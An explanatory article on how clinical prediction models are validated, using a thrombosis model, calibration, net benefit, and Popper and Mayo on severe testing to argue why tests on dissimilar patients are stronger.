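# Testing predictive models on people unlike their training sample

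## What a clinical prediction model is and how its accuracy is tested

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a person, such as age, symptoms and blood results, into an estimated risk. Diagnostic models estimate the risk that the person has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the risk of an outcome, such as a heart attack, within a set time. Researchers build the model from the records of one group of people, the development sample, and doctors then use it on others. Well-known examples are the Framingham scores for heart disease and the Gail model for breast cancer. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that nearly 250,000 articles reporting new models had appeared by 2024.

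A doctor using a prediction model needs to know whether its accuracy extends to the patient being treated. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) mentions an elderly patient with several illnesses. If the development sample included few such people, the doctor has reason to hesitate before relying on the model. The paper also contains a small model for deep vein thrombosis that is simple enough to work through by hand.

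### A model for clots in the leg

Deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot in a leg vein. The clot may travel to the lungs and block blood flow there, which can kill. But a sore, swollen leg usually has some other cause, and patients need a referral for the ultrasound scan that determines whether they have a clot. A model that identifies patients at very low risk could spare them the referral.

Debray and colleagues built their model on 1,295 primary care patients, 22% of whom had a clot. The sample matches, in size and make-up, a cohort described in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008). That cohort consisted of consecutive adults whose general practitioners suspected a clot, mainly because of a painful and swollen or red leg. Each patient had an ultrasound scan, repeated a week later if the first was normal, and a D-dimer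 test, which measures fragments that clots leave in the blood as they break down. The D-dimer was abnormal in 271 of the 289 patients with a clot and in 621 of the 1,006 without one, so only 30% of patients with an abnormal result had a clot.

The model combines the D-dimer result with seven other yes/no characteristics, using logistic regression. This method gives each characteristic a weight, choosing the weights that make the outcomes in the development sample most probable. To use the model, a doctor starts from a constant, −5.02, and adds the weight of every characteristic the patient has. The total is the linear predictor, which a standard formula converts into a risk:

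risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−linear predictor))

| Characteristic | Weight | Multiplies the odds of a clot by |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Uses oral contraceptives | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Has cancer | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Recent surgery | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| No leg trauma | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Swollen (distended) veins | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Calves differ by 3 cm or more | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Abnormal D-dimer | 2.43 | 11.4 |

For a man with no leg injury, calves that differ by at least 3 cm and an abnormal D-dimer, the linear predictor is −5.02 + 0.71 + 0.67 + 1.15 + 2.43 = −0.06, which gives a clot risk of about 49%. If his D-dimer were normal, the 2.43 would drop out, leaving −2.49 and a risk of about 8%. Across all possible patients, the predicted risk ranges from under 1% to about 81%.

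Some of the weights are imprecise estimates. Only 6% of the development sample, roughly 78 people, had cancer, and the standard error of the cancer weight (0.26) is half the size of the weight. Debray and colleagues offered the model as an illustration, not as a recommended way to diagnose thrombosis. *Two point-of-care test-based approaches for the exclusion of deep vein thrombosis* describes the points score that Dutch general practitioners use in practice. Each item on a checklist is worth one or two points, and a total below 4 counts as low risk.

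### Measuring accuracy

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people by risk. Its usual measure is the C-statistic, the chance that a person with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For yes/no outcomes it equals the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so many papers call it the AUC. The thrombosis model reached 0.79 in its development sample, so if 100 random pairs each had one patient with a clot and one without, the model would give the patient with the clot the higher risk in about 79 of them. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 may be high in fields with strong predictors, while 0.6 may be high where prediction is harder.

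The C-statistic depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can be high even when the risks themselves are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX had a C-statistic of 0.91. If all its predicted risks were divided by 100, the C-statistic would still be 0.91, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would be given a risk of about 1%.

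Checking a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, reveals this kind of error. If a well calibrated thrombosis model gives 100 patients a risk of 49%, about 49 of them have a clot. The crudest check compares the sum of everyone's predicted risks with the number of cases. ADNEX did poorly on this check despite its excellent ranking. The women had 23% more cancers than it predicted, and it underestimated risk across almost the whole range of predictions.

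A model can also predict the right total number of events but spread its predicted risks too widely or too narrowly. The calibration slope measures this. Analysts fit a logistic regression to the test data with the model's linear predictor as the only variable, and the slope is that variable's weight. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If the slope is 0.72 and nothing else is wrong, people with a predicted risk of 88% have an actual risk of about 81%, and people with a predicted risk of 12% have an actual risk of about 19%. Riley and colleagues found a slope of 0.72 when they tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The model's predicted total was almost perfect (1.01 observed deaths for each expected one), and its C-statistic was 0.81.

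How much did that slope matter? Perhaps not a lot. The errors lay mostly among patients with predicted risks above 20%, whom doctors would treat as high-risk anyway. Net benefit brings this sort of consideration into the measurement. It requires a decision threshold, the risk at which a doctor would act, and the threshold implies a rate of exchange. Someone who would choose extensive surgery at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so a false positive costs a ninth of what a true positive is worth. At that threshold ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 of those without:

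net benefit = 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.44

This net benefit is hard to interpret without comparing it with the alternatives. The net benefit is 0 if nobody has extensive surgery and 0.43 if all 894 women do. The model does only slightly better than operating on everyone. Following it would have spared 296 women unnecessary extensive surgery but missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, avoiding 296 operations offsets about 33 missed cancers. Subtracting the 20 gives the model a net advantage equivalent to about 13 cancers among the 894 women.

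The man with the normal D-dimer and the 8% risk would be referred for a scan at a 5% threshold but not at a 10% threshold. Choosing between these thresholds requires a medical judgement about harms, which no statistic can provide.

### The kinds of validation

Measuring a model's accuracy is usually called validation, though Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, dislike the term because it suggests a seal of approval. The meaning of the result depends on whose data were used to test the model.

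The easiest way to test a model is on the sample used to develop it. The result, called the apparent performance, is usually too good, because fitting picks up accidents of the sample along with real patterns. This is overfitting, and it is worst when the sample is small and there are many predictors. Collins and colleagues demonstrated the effect using the records of 20,207 injured patients from a trial called CRASH-2. They built models of death within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise, and repeated this 500 times at each of several sample sizes between 200 and 10,000. A model built on all the records had a C-statistic of 0.815. In small samples the apparent C-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was well above the true value. In very large samples the exaggeration almost disappeared.

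Internal validation is meant to remove that exaggeration without collecting new data. In cross-validation, researchers divide the development sample into, say, ten parts, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. In bootstrapping, they draw a new sample of the same size from the original, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and rebuild the model on it from scratch. They compare the rebuilt model's accuracy on its own sample with its accuracy on the original one. The average gap over several hundred repeats is the optimism, which they subtract from the apparent performance. Many researchers instead split the data at random into one part for building the model and another for testing it. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it wastes data and tempts researchers to split again until the result looks good.

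When data come from several hospitals, regions or studies, researchers can use internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one whole cluster at a time instead of a random tenth. Researchers developing a British model for patients in hospital with covid-19 used this method on 74,944 people in nine regions, each time building the model on eight regions and testing it on the ninth. The C-statistic was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region they tested.

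External validation tests the finished model on people who played no part in building it. Moons, Kengne and colleagues, in *Risk prediction models* (2012), distinguish three forms:

- Temporal validation uses patients from the same institution at a different, usually later, time. Much stays the same, often including the entry criteria and the way staff measure things.
- Geographical validation moves to other hospitals or countries, where the patients, the definitions and the measurements are all likelier to differ.
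- Domain validation takes the model to people of a markedly different kind. Examples are a thrombosis model from hospital patients tried in general practice, a heart-risk score from healthy people tried in people with type 2 diabetes, or an adult model tried in children.

These forms of testing can overlap, since a test in another country usually also takes place in another year. Debray and colleagues tested their thrombosis model on three further groups, two from primary care and one from hospital care.

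Every form of validation leaves the model unchanged. Researchers take the original constant and weights, feed in the new patients' characteristics and compare the resulting risks with what happened. Moons and colleagues stress that repeating the original analysis on new people, to see whether the same predictors and weights emerge, is not validation, and neither is refitting the weights. When Debray and colleagues refitted the thrombosis formula to 791 other primary care patients for comparison, the D-dimer weight was 3.95 instead of 2.43. With the refitted weights, the man with the 49% risk would have a risk of 34%. The refitted formula is a new model, and however well it fits the 791 patients, that fit does not measure the old model's accuracy.

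To test a model unchanged, researchers need its full specification, which often only the original team has. Arshi and colleagues examined a random sample of 109 articles that presented new regression-based models. Only 37 gave the final model. Internal validation was reported in 27 of the articles and external validation in 14.

### Reproducibility and transportability

These procedures address two different questions, which Justice, Covinsky and Berlin separated in 1999 in *Assessing the Generalizability of Prognostic Information*. Reproducibility is a model's ability to predict accurately for new patients from the same population as the development sample. Transportability is its ability to do so for patients "drawn from a different but plausibly related population" (quoted in *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers*).

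Internal validation can test only reproducibility, since it uses no other population. External validation can test either reproducibility or transportability. Debray and colleagues point out that a new sample from another town can resemble the development sample so closely that the test checks only reproducibility. They therefore treat the similarity of the two populations, which they call relatedness, as a matter of degree that researchers should measure.

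Moons and colleagues also limit who counts as "related". For a diagnostic model, they mean people whom doctors suspect of having the same disease, and for a prognostic model, people at risk of the same event. A thrombosis model can fairly be tested on hospital patients or very old people with suspected thrombosis, but its failure on people who only have sprained wrists would be irrelevant.

### Randomised trials as a source of data

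Some of the data in these examples came from randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to treatments by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a clear difference afterwards points to the treatment. Trial data suit model-building because they are generally of high quality, but the participants are a selected group. Each trial has rules about who may enter, commonly based on age, severity of disease and other illnesses, and people who qualify must still hear of the trial, agree to join and keep the appointments.

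*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which only about 20% of people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders would have been eligible for a typical trial. The ineligible people had a higher risk of being admitted to hospital with psychosis, so a model built on trial participants could underestimate that risk for the patients psychiatrists ordinarily see.

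## Why testing on dissimilar people is the stronger test

Moons and colleagues rank the forms of external validation by strictness, with temporal validation at the bottom and domain validation at the top. The more the new situation differs from the development study, they write, "the stronger the test of generalisability".

Models usually lose accuracy on unfamiliar patients, but a harder test is not automatically a better one. A student of French would do badly in a Portuguese exam, and the teacher would learn very little from the result. The case for testing on dissimilar people therefore has to rest on something other than difficulty.

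### What a test on similar people cannot detect

Some patterns in a development sample hold for people in general. For example, clots shed fragments as they break down, so an abnormal D-dimer should accompany clots in any country. Other patterns arise by chance in the few hundred people sampled. Cross-validation and bootstrapping are meant to catch these, since a chance pattern is unlikely to recur in other patients.

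Local regularities are harder to catch because they come from the way one place works. They reappear in each new group of patients from that place, and a larger sample makes them look more reliable. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, describe a case in which pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than those without it, because doctors had given them more intensive care. A model fitted to such records would treat asthma as a sign of low risk, and its predictions would be right for as long as doctors kept treating these patients as urgent cases. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospital would seem to confirm it, but testing it at a hospital that gave asthma no special attention would show that its predictions depended on that extra care.

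*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that researchers trained to detect hip fractures on 17,587 X-rays and tested on 5,970 others set aside by a random split. Its C-statistic was 0.78. When they compared patients with fractures only to patients without fractures who were similar in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the C-statistic fell to 0.67. Some of that fall does not reflect a flaw in the network, because age is a real risk factor for fractures and matching removes its contribution. But when they also matched on the scanner's make and model and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, the C-statistic dropped to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Much of the network's apparent skill came from the circumstances in which staff took the X-rays. The random split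 could not reveal this because the test X-rays were ordered and taken in the same circumstances as the training X-rays.

A model that performs well in its development sample may have captured a relation that holds for people generally, or one that holds only for people like those in the sample. Either way, we would expect it to pass a test on similar people. A test on dissimilar people can distinguish the two possibilities because only there do they lead to different expectations.

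### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper made much the same argument about scientific theories. In his lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957), he described telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately explained the case by his theory, although he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper objected that every conceivable case fitted the theory, so one more fit gave it almost no support.

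Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Nobody would have predicted this before Einstein, and astronomers could check it during an eclipse. The observations of 1919 could have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it results from a risky prediction, and that some theories are more exposed to refutation than others. Debray and colleagues noticed that their own approach to validation strongly resembles this idea.

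Unlike Einstein's theory, a prediction model outputs probabilities, so no single patient can refute it, and a sound model can fail a test by bad luck. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has adapted Popper's idea to statistical claims. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A good result on similar patients meets the first condition but does badly on the second, because a model that relies on local patterns would probably have done just as well.

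*Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes an extreme case. Between 2007 and 2010, Duke University enrolled more than 100 cancer patients in trials of a model that was supposed to match them to the chemotherapy that would work for them. In 2014 it emerged that a student had warned about how the team built the model. The team had kept only the samples that fitted best in cross-validation and discarded over half of the originals. A worthless model would also pass under that procedure, and Mayo calls this sort of result "bad evidence, no test". When researchers at another cancer centre applied the same methods but kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

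A test can have a milder form of this defect even when no data are discarded. A model fitted to a local sample is still very likely to pass a careful test on patients nearly identical to those in that sample.

### A worked example with invented probabilities

This example illustrates how much difference this makes, using invented probabilities only to make the reasoning exact. Suppose 200 models all look good in their development samples. The fitted relation holds for people generally in 100 of them, and only for people like the development sample in the other 100. Someone who picks a model at random has an even chance of picking a general one.

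Researchers could test the model in a population similar to the development sample, in one clearly different from it, or in one so different that even a model that generalizes well would usually predict poorly.

| Test population | Chance that a general model passes | Chance that a local model passes | Belief that the model is general, after a pass | The same, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
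| Similar | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Different | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Remote | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

The belief columns show the percentage of passing models that are general. In the similar population, 95 general models and 85 local ones pass, so 95 of the 180 passing models, or 53%, are general. Before the test, 50% of the models were general, which means that passing in this population is almost no evidence of generality. In the different population, 80 general models and 20 local ones pass, so 80% of the passing models are general.

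Repeatedly testing a model on similar people is a poor substitute for testing it on dissimilar people. Even if each pass were independent evidence, a model would need to pass 13 tests in similar populations to match one pass in a different population. The passes aren't independent, because a model that passed the first similar test by relying on a local pattern will probably pass the next one for the same reason. Popper made roughly this objection to Adler's appeal to his "thousandfold experience".

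In the remote population 35 models pass and 30 of them are general, so a pass raises the probability that a model is general from 50% to 86%, higher than a pass in any other population. But 165 models fail there, including 70 general ones, so a failure lowers the probability only to 42%. Sound models fail in remote populations for reasons unrelated to the relation under test. Staff may measure things differently, for instance. One item in the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, is whether another diagnosis is less likely than an embolism. Van Calster and colleagues report an agreement score of only 0.50 between clinicians on this item, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model fitted to loosely taken measurements may even do worse on patients whose doctors follow a stricter protocol.

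Failure on people similar to the training sample is much stronger evidence that a model is not general than failure on dissimilar people. General models hardly ever fail on similar people, so a failure there lowers the probability that the model is general to 25%.

Averaged over passes and failures, the test moves belief by 5 percentage points in the similar population, 30 in the different one and 12 or 13 in the remote one. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) offers a formal way to score whole tests like this, by how much the result is expected to change the odds between two hypotheses in either direction. With the invented figures, the test in the different population is again the best, since a typical result there changes the odds by a factor of about 4, compared with 1.2 in the similar population and 1.8 in the remote one.

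This limits the claim by Moons and colleagues. In the example, a pass keeps becoming more valuable as the patients become less familiar, but the test as a whole becomes more valuable only up to a point. Moons and colleagues also require the new people to be "related" to the original ones, which keeps researchers from going too far past that point.

Mayo would object to this calculation because it assigns a probability to a claim before the test. In her account, severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and a probable claim can still be badly tested. For a pass-or-fail test, her second condition comes down to the chance that a local model fails, which is 15% in the similar population, 80% in the different one and 95% in the remote one. The remote test is therefore the most severe, even though most sound models also fail it. Both approaches rank the test in the similar population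 last, but they differ on which test ranks first.

Her more relevant objection here is that comparing a claim with only one rival can make weak evidence look strong. Seeing a single white swan counts overwhelmingly for "90% of swans are white" if the only alternative is "all swans are black", yet it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, suppose the rival to a general model were a worthless one, with a 5% chance of passing in the similar population. A pass there would then lift belief in the general model from 50% to 95%, even though the test itself had not changed. A good result on similar patients is often strong evidence that a model is better than noise, but very little evidence that it will work on other kinds of people. A phrase such as "externally validated" does not distinguish the two.

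The argument also depends on the local model's chance of passing falling faster than the general model's. If the figures for the different population had been 0.60 and 0.50, a pass would have moved belief only to 55%. This could easily happen if researchers took the pneumonia model to another continent, but to hospitals that also put asthmatic patients in intensive care. The local pattern would still hold, so the model would pass, and the test would be weak despite the distance. The test's strength depends on whether the new people differ in the respect on which the model might depend, and researchers do not always know what that is.

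### Measuring how different the people are

Whether a new sample is "similar" or "different" has so far been a matter of judgement. Debray and colleagues proposed a way to measure how closely it resembles the development sample. In a validation study, researchers would take this measurement first, then measure the model's accuracy in the new sample, and finally interpret that accuracy in light of the resemblance. Typical validation studies include only the second step.

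The first step is to pool the two samples and fit a second logistic regression, the membership model, which estimates each person's chance of belonging to the development sample. Its variables include at least the original predictors and the outcome. The model's C-statistic measures how well it tells the two samples apart, and a higher value means they differ more. At 0.5, the samples are indistinguishable on these variables.

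Debray and colleagues applied this to the three samples on which they tested their thrombosis model.

| Sample | Setting | Patients | Had a clot | Membership model's C-statistic | Thrombosis model's C-statistic | Calibration slope | Correction needed to the linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.90 | −0.52 |
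| Validation 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Validation 3 | Hospital care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.12 | +0.64 |

The last column shows how far off the predicted risks were overall. It is the amount to add to everyone's linear predictor so that the average predicted risk matches the frequency of clots. A negative number means the model predicted too many clots.

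The first validation sample is external by any formal definition, but the membership model could barely distinguish its patients from the development patients. The linear predictor, which Debray and colleagues use as a second measure of resemblance, also had nearly the same distribution in both groups, with means of −1.72 and −1.75 and standard deviations of 1.45 and 1.47. They concluded that this validation had tested the prediction model's reproducibility and provided little evidence about its transportability. It corresponds to the test in the similar population in the invented example.

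The other two samples were easier to tell apart from the development sample. In the second, 46% of patients had an abnormal D-dimer, compared with 69% in the development sample, and nobody used oral contraceptives. In the third, twice as many patients had cancer and far fewer had a clear difference in size between their calves. Debray and colleagues judged that the thrombosis model transported reasonably well to both.

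The third sample came from hospital care, which counts as domain validation, the strictest kind, while the second came from primary care, like the training sample. Yet the membership model separated the second sample from the training sample slightly better than it did the third (0.71 versus 0.68). So the type of validation is only a rough guide to how different the people are.

The model's C-statistic was also higher in the two dissimilar samples than in its development sample, because the linear predictor was more widely spread in both. They contained more patients who were clearly at high or clearly at low risk, and such patients are easier to rank. A C-statistic of 0.85 among hospital patients therefore does not mean that the formula suits them better. Judging by its calibration, it seems to suit them worse. The average linear predictor was lower in hospital than in the development sample,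 so the model predicted fewer clots, but clots were just as common. A hospital patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of roughly 32%. Debray and colleagues suspected that the formula left out something important about hospital patients, and they recommended adjusting both its constant and its slope for this setting.

The model was also miscalibrated in the sample most similar to the training sample, where patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 13%. So a low membership C-statistic doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It does make errors like this one easier to interpret, because little else differed between the samples.

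The measure requires individual patient records from the development sample, which teams validating somebody else's model often lack. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers always to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. Others can approximate the missing records from the averages of the predictors and the correlations between them, but this hides subtler differences. The membership model also can't detect differences in anything outside its list of variables. For example, the hip fracture network would look safe in a new hospital with patients of the same age, weight and fracture rate, even if the hospital had entirely different scanners.

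*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that the distributions of predictors or outcomes alone cannot show where an error or bias comes from. For example, if D-dimer results are lower in a new sample, the patients may be healthier, or the laboratory may use a different test kit. These causes call for different responses, but a C-statistic of 0.71 could occur with either.

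### Testing where the model will be used

Testing on dissimilar people may matter little to a doctor choosing a model for one clinic, who needs to know whether it works for that clinic's own patients. A good result on another continent does not settle that. Researchers call a test designed around this need targeted validation. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) credit the term to Sperrin and colleagues, who want researchers to test a model in the population and setting where it will be used and to report any remaining difference as a "validation gap". On this view, a test on more dissimilar people is not better in itself, and a careful internal validation may be enough when the development sample already represents the intended patients.

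Riley and colleagues similarly write that a validation study has little value unless it represents the people and setting the model is meant for. They give the example of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that enrolled only people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model there is convenient, but doctors still won't know how well it works for younger or older people.

Futoma and colleagues go further and call broad generalisability a myth in most cases. They imagine a large teaching hospital, A, that builds a system to spot patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. It works well there and helps staff to prevent outbreaks, but a rural partner hospital, B, adopts it and gets poor results. Hospital A has a programme that controls the use of antibiotics and hospital B does not, and the system had come to depend on that programme without anyone noticing. Futoma and colleagues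 think it would be absurd for hospital A to stop using the system for this reason. Information about local practice is often highly predictive, and a model that leaves it out in order to work everywhere may end up mediocre everywhere. They blame the demand for universal models partly on journals, which want results that interest many readers, and partly on software vendors, who want to sell one product to many hospitals.

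*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that, in intensive care, simpler models trained only on local data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere. It also found that models of low and medium complexity transferred between hospitals better than highly flexible ones. The second finding fits the argument that testing on dissimilar people is the stronger test, since a flexible model can fit more of the patterns specific to its training data.

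Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are asking different questions. Hospital A asked whether the system works at hospital A, and a later test there is the right way to find out. The argument that dissimilar people provide a stronger test is about whether a model works for people beyond those already tested, so it applies only to researchers who claim that it does.

But the claim is harder to avoid than it seems, because hospital A will use the system on next year's patients, and its antibiotic programme may be cut in the next budget. Futoma and colleagues say that if the programme ends, the staff should know to update the system. In the story, they know this because the system failed at hospital B and somebody investigated. Testing at hospital B did not improve predictions at hospital A, but it revealed that those predictions depend on the programme, which a hundred successful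 months at hospital A would not have done.

A model's intended patients may differ from its development sample. If general practitioners plan to use the thrombosis model on frail people with several illnesses, and the development sample had few of them, a targeted validation is also a test on dissimilar people. No one can run a targeted validation everywhere in advance, and a small clinic without usable records, for example, has to infer how well the model will work from results elsewhere. Riley and colleagues allow for this when they add that each good result in a different population makes a model more likely to be useful in untested populations, which is a milder version of the stronger-test argument.

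Even Futoma and colleagues want models to generalize broadly when the goal is to learn about a disease. If scientists use a model to find blood markers that predict a dangerous immune reaction in covid-19, for example, the markers it finds should not depend on which machine the hospital bought.

### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "validated" or "externally valid", however well it has performed, because patients and measurements differ from place to place and change over time. A single external validation tests the model in only one place at one time. They also argue that the usual standards for a pass, such as a C-statistic above 0.7 or a confidence interval that includes the original value, have no scientific basis.

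A model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19 illustrates the first two reasons. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The groups' average age ranged from 45 to 71, and their share of men from 45% to 74%. The pooled C-statistic was a respectable 0.77, but the researchers estimated that the result for a new group would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths would probably fall between 0.23 and 1.89, so a hospital that adopted the model might see about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. Any one of the 24 tests could have misled readers if it had been published alone.

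A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, already overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland at the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, when 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

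Popper took a similar position on theories, which are corroborated when they survive a severe test but remain open to refutation by the next one. In the invented example, a model that passed in three different populations, each counted as independent evidence, would reach a probability of generality of about 98%. A fourth pass would raise that probability further, but never to 100%. Van Calster and colleagues likewise say that good results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, but would not guarantee good results at the next one. The lack of a guarantee is compatible with some evidence being much stronger than other evidence.

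Their examples are a bigger problem for the division of models into general and local. The covid-19 model ranked patients fairly well almost everywhere, but its predictions of the number of deaths were far off in many places. With enough test populations, researchers can estimate how much accuracy varies from one population to the next instead of sorting models into two categories. That estimate is more useful than a label, but it still requires populations that differ. Twenty-four groups of near-identical patients would have produced a narrow range and false confidence in the model.

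### Saying what a validation is meant to estimate

Many validation studies never state which question they address. Alpers and Westphal examined 90 publications from 2021 that appeared to contain an external validation. About 56% gave a specific goal, such as accuracy at other sites or in later years. Another 26% were vague about the goal, and 19% only discussed external validation as future work. From an automated search of abstracts, they estimate that about 14% of the 4,354 publications on clinical prediction models in 2025 described an external validation.

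Their remedy borrows the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, from clinical trial methodology. Researchers first describe the accuracy they want to know, given how doctors will use the model. They specify the prediction task, the model and the performance measures, along with the patients, the clinical context and the technical requirements, all three of which may differ between development and use. They then describe the accuracy that their data allow them to estimate. The differences between the two descriptions are the validation gap. A team that wants to know how a model performs in nursing homes but has data only from general practice can report that specific gap instead of writing vaguely that "further external validation is needed".

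Alpers and Westphal tested this on the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They took the five countries with the most patients and used a machine learning method to predict death within 14 days from 21 variables recorded at the start. In each round of internal-external cross-validation, they trained models on four countries, then compared accuracy on held-out patients from those countries with accuracy in the fifth. Because each round produces new models, this measures how well the method of building models transports.

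The C-statistic was on average only 0.012 lower in the new country, with a confidence interval from 0.051 lower to 0.028 higher. Taken alone, this result counts against the idea that unfamiliar patients are a much harder test. But all the hospitals followed one trial protocol, with the same entry rules and the same limit of 48 hours since the first symptoms. Alpers and Westphal acknowledge that the framework has no measure of distance between populations, so patients in the "new country" may have differed only slightly. If so, a general model and a local one would both show a small drop.

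For models trained on 5,000 patients, Alpers and Westphal estimated a C-statistic of 0.78 in familiar countries, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.83. The estimate for a new country was only slightly lower, at 0.77, but its interval was about twice as wide, from 0.67 to 0.88.

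## Theory and simulation on why accuracy usually falls

At least six things can make a prediction model less accurate in new patients. Some are faults in the model, while others are differences between the original and new patients that would affect even a flawless model. They reduce different measures of accuracy. A model can rank new patients by risk as well as ever but estimate every patient's risk wrongly, and it can also rank patients poorly when its risk estimates are correct.

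The table uses the term case mix for the distribution of characteristics and outcomes in a group of patients.

| Cause | C-statistic in the new patients | Calibration in the new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Lower | Slope below 1 |
| Narrower case mix | Lower | Unchanged if the model is correct |
| Weaker predictor effects | Lower | Slope below 1 |
| Different baseline risk | About the same | All risks too high, or all too low |
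| Less precise measurement | Lower | Slope below 1 |
| Selection into the sample | Higher or lower | Depends on what decided who got in |

### Overfitting

Overfitting damages calibration as well as ranking. If the cancer patients in a small sample happen to have unusually many clots, the model's weight for cancer will be too large. Chance can also make a weight too small, but overfitting tends to exaggerate the weights, so the predicted risks are too far apart and the calibration slope in new patients is below 1.

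*Clinical correlates, procedural benchmarks, and reperfusion–outcome dissociation after mechanical thrombectomy* gives a severe example from stroke patients whose doctors had removed a clot from a brain artery. The researchers modelled which patients would be living independently 90 days later. Bootstrap correction lowered their larger model's apparent C-statistic from 0.703 to 0.600 and gave a calibration slope of 0.47. If that slope were the only calibration error, a predicted chance of 90% would correspond to a real chance of about 74%. A standard score of stroke severity had a C-statistic of 0.590 on its own, so the other predictors added almost nothing.

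Researchers disagree on how many patients a model needs to avoid this. According to *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), an early rule required 10 patients with the outcome per predictor, or 100 for a model with ten predictors. Later work found figures from 5 to 20 per predictor, depending on how strongly the predictors correlate and whether the method limits the size of the weights. Researchers can also shrink all the weights by a common factor after fitting, but they have to estimate that factor from the same small sample.

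Overfitting lowers a model's accuracy even among new patients from the same population. A drop in accuracy in a dissimilar population therefore proves little about transportability until researchers have used internal validation to estimate how much of that drop overfitting would cause anyway.

### A narrower range of patients

Take two men from the thrombosis example, one with a clot risk of 49% and one with a risk of 8%. Suppose that both risks are correct and that exactly one of the men has a clot. The chance that it is the man with the higher risk is

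(0.49 × 0.92) / (0.49 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.51) = 0.92

For two men with correct risks of 20% and 15%, the same calculation gives 0.59. The model gives all four men the correct risk, but it will often rank the two with similar risks the wrong way round. In a clinic whose patients resemble one another, most pairs have similar risks, so the C-statistic is low.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose that the linear predictor follows a normal distribution among patients with the outcome and another among patients without it, both with standard deviation s. If the model is correct, the averages of the two groups are s² apart. The difference between a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without it then has an average of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The C-statistic is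 the chance that this difference is positive:

C = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The C-statistic is 0.76 when s is 1, 0.69 when s is 0.7 and 0.64 when s is 0.5. It falls because the patients become more alike, not because the model becomes wrong. This might happen if researchers tested a model that relies heavily on age only on people in their early sixties. Trials with tight entry rules produce samples of this kind.

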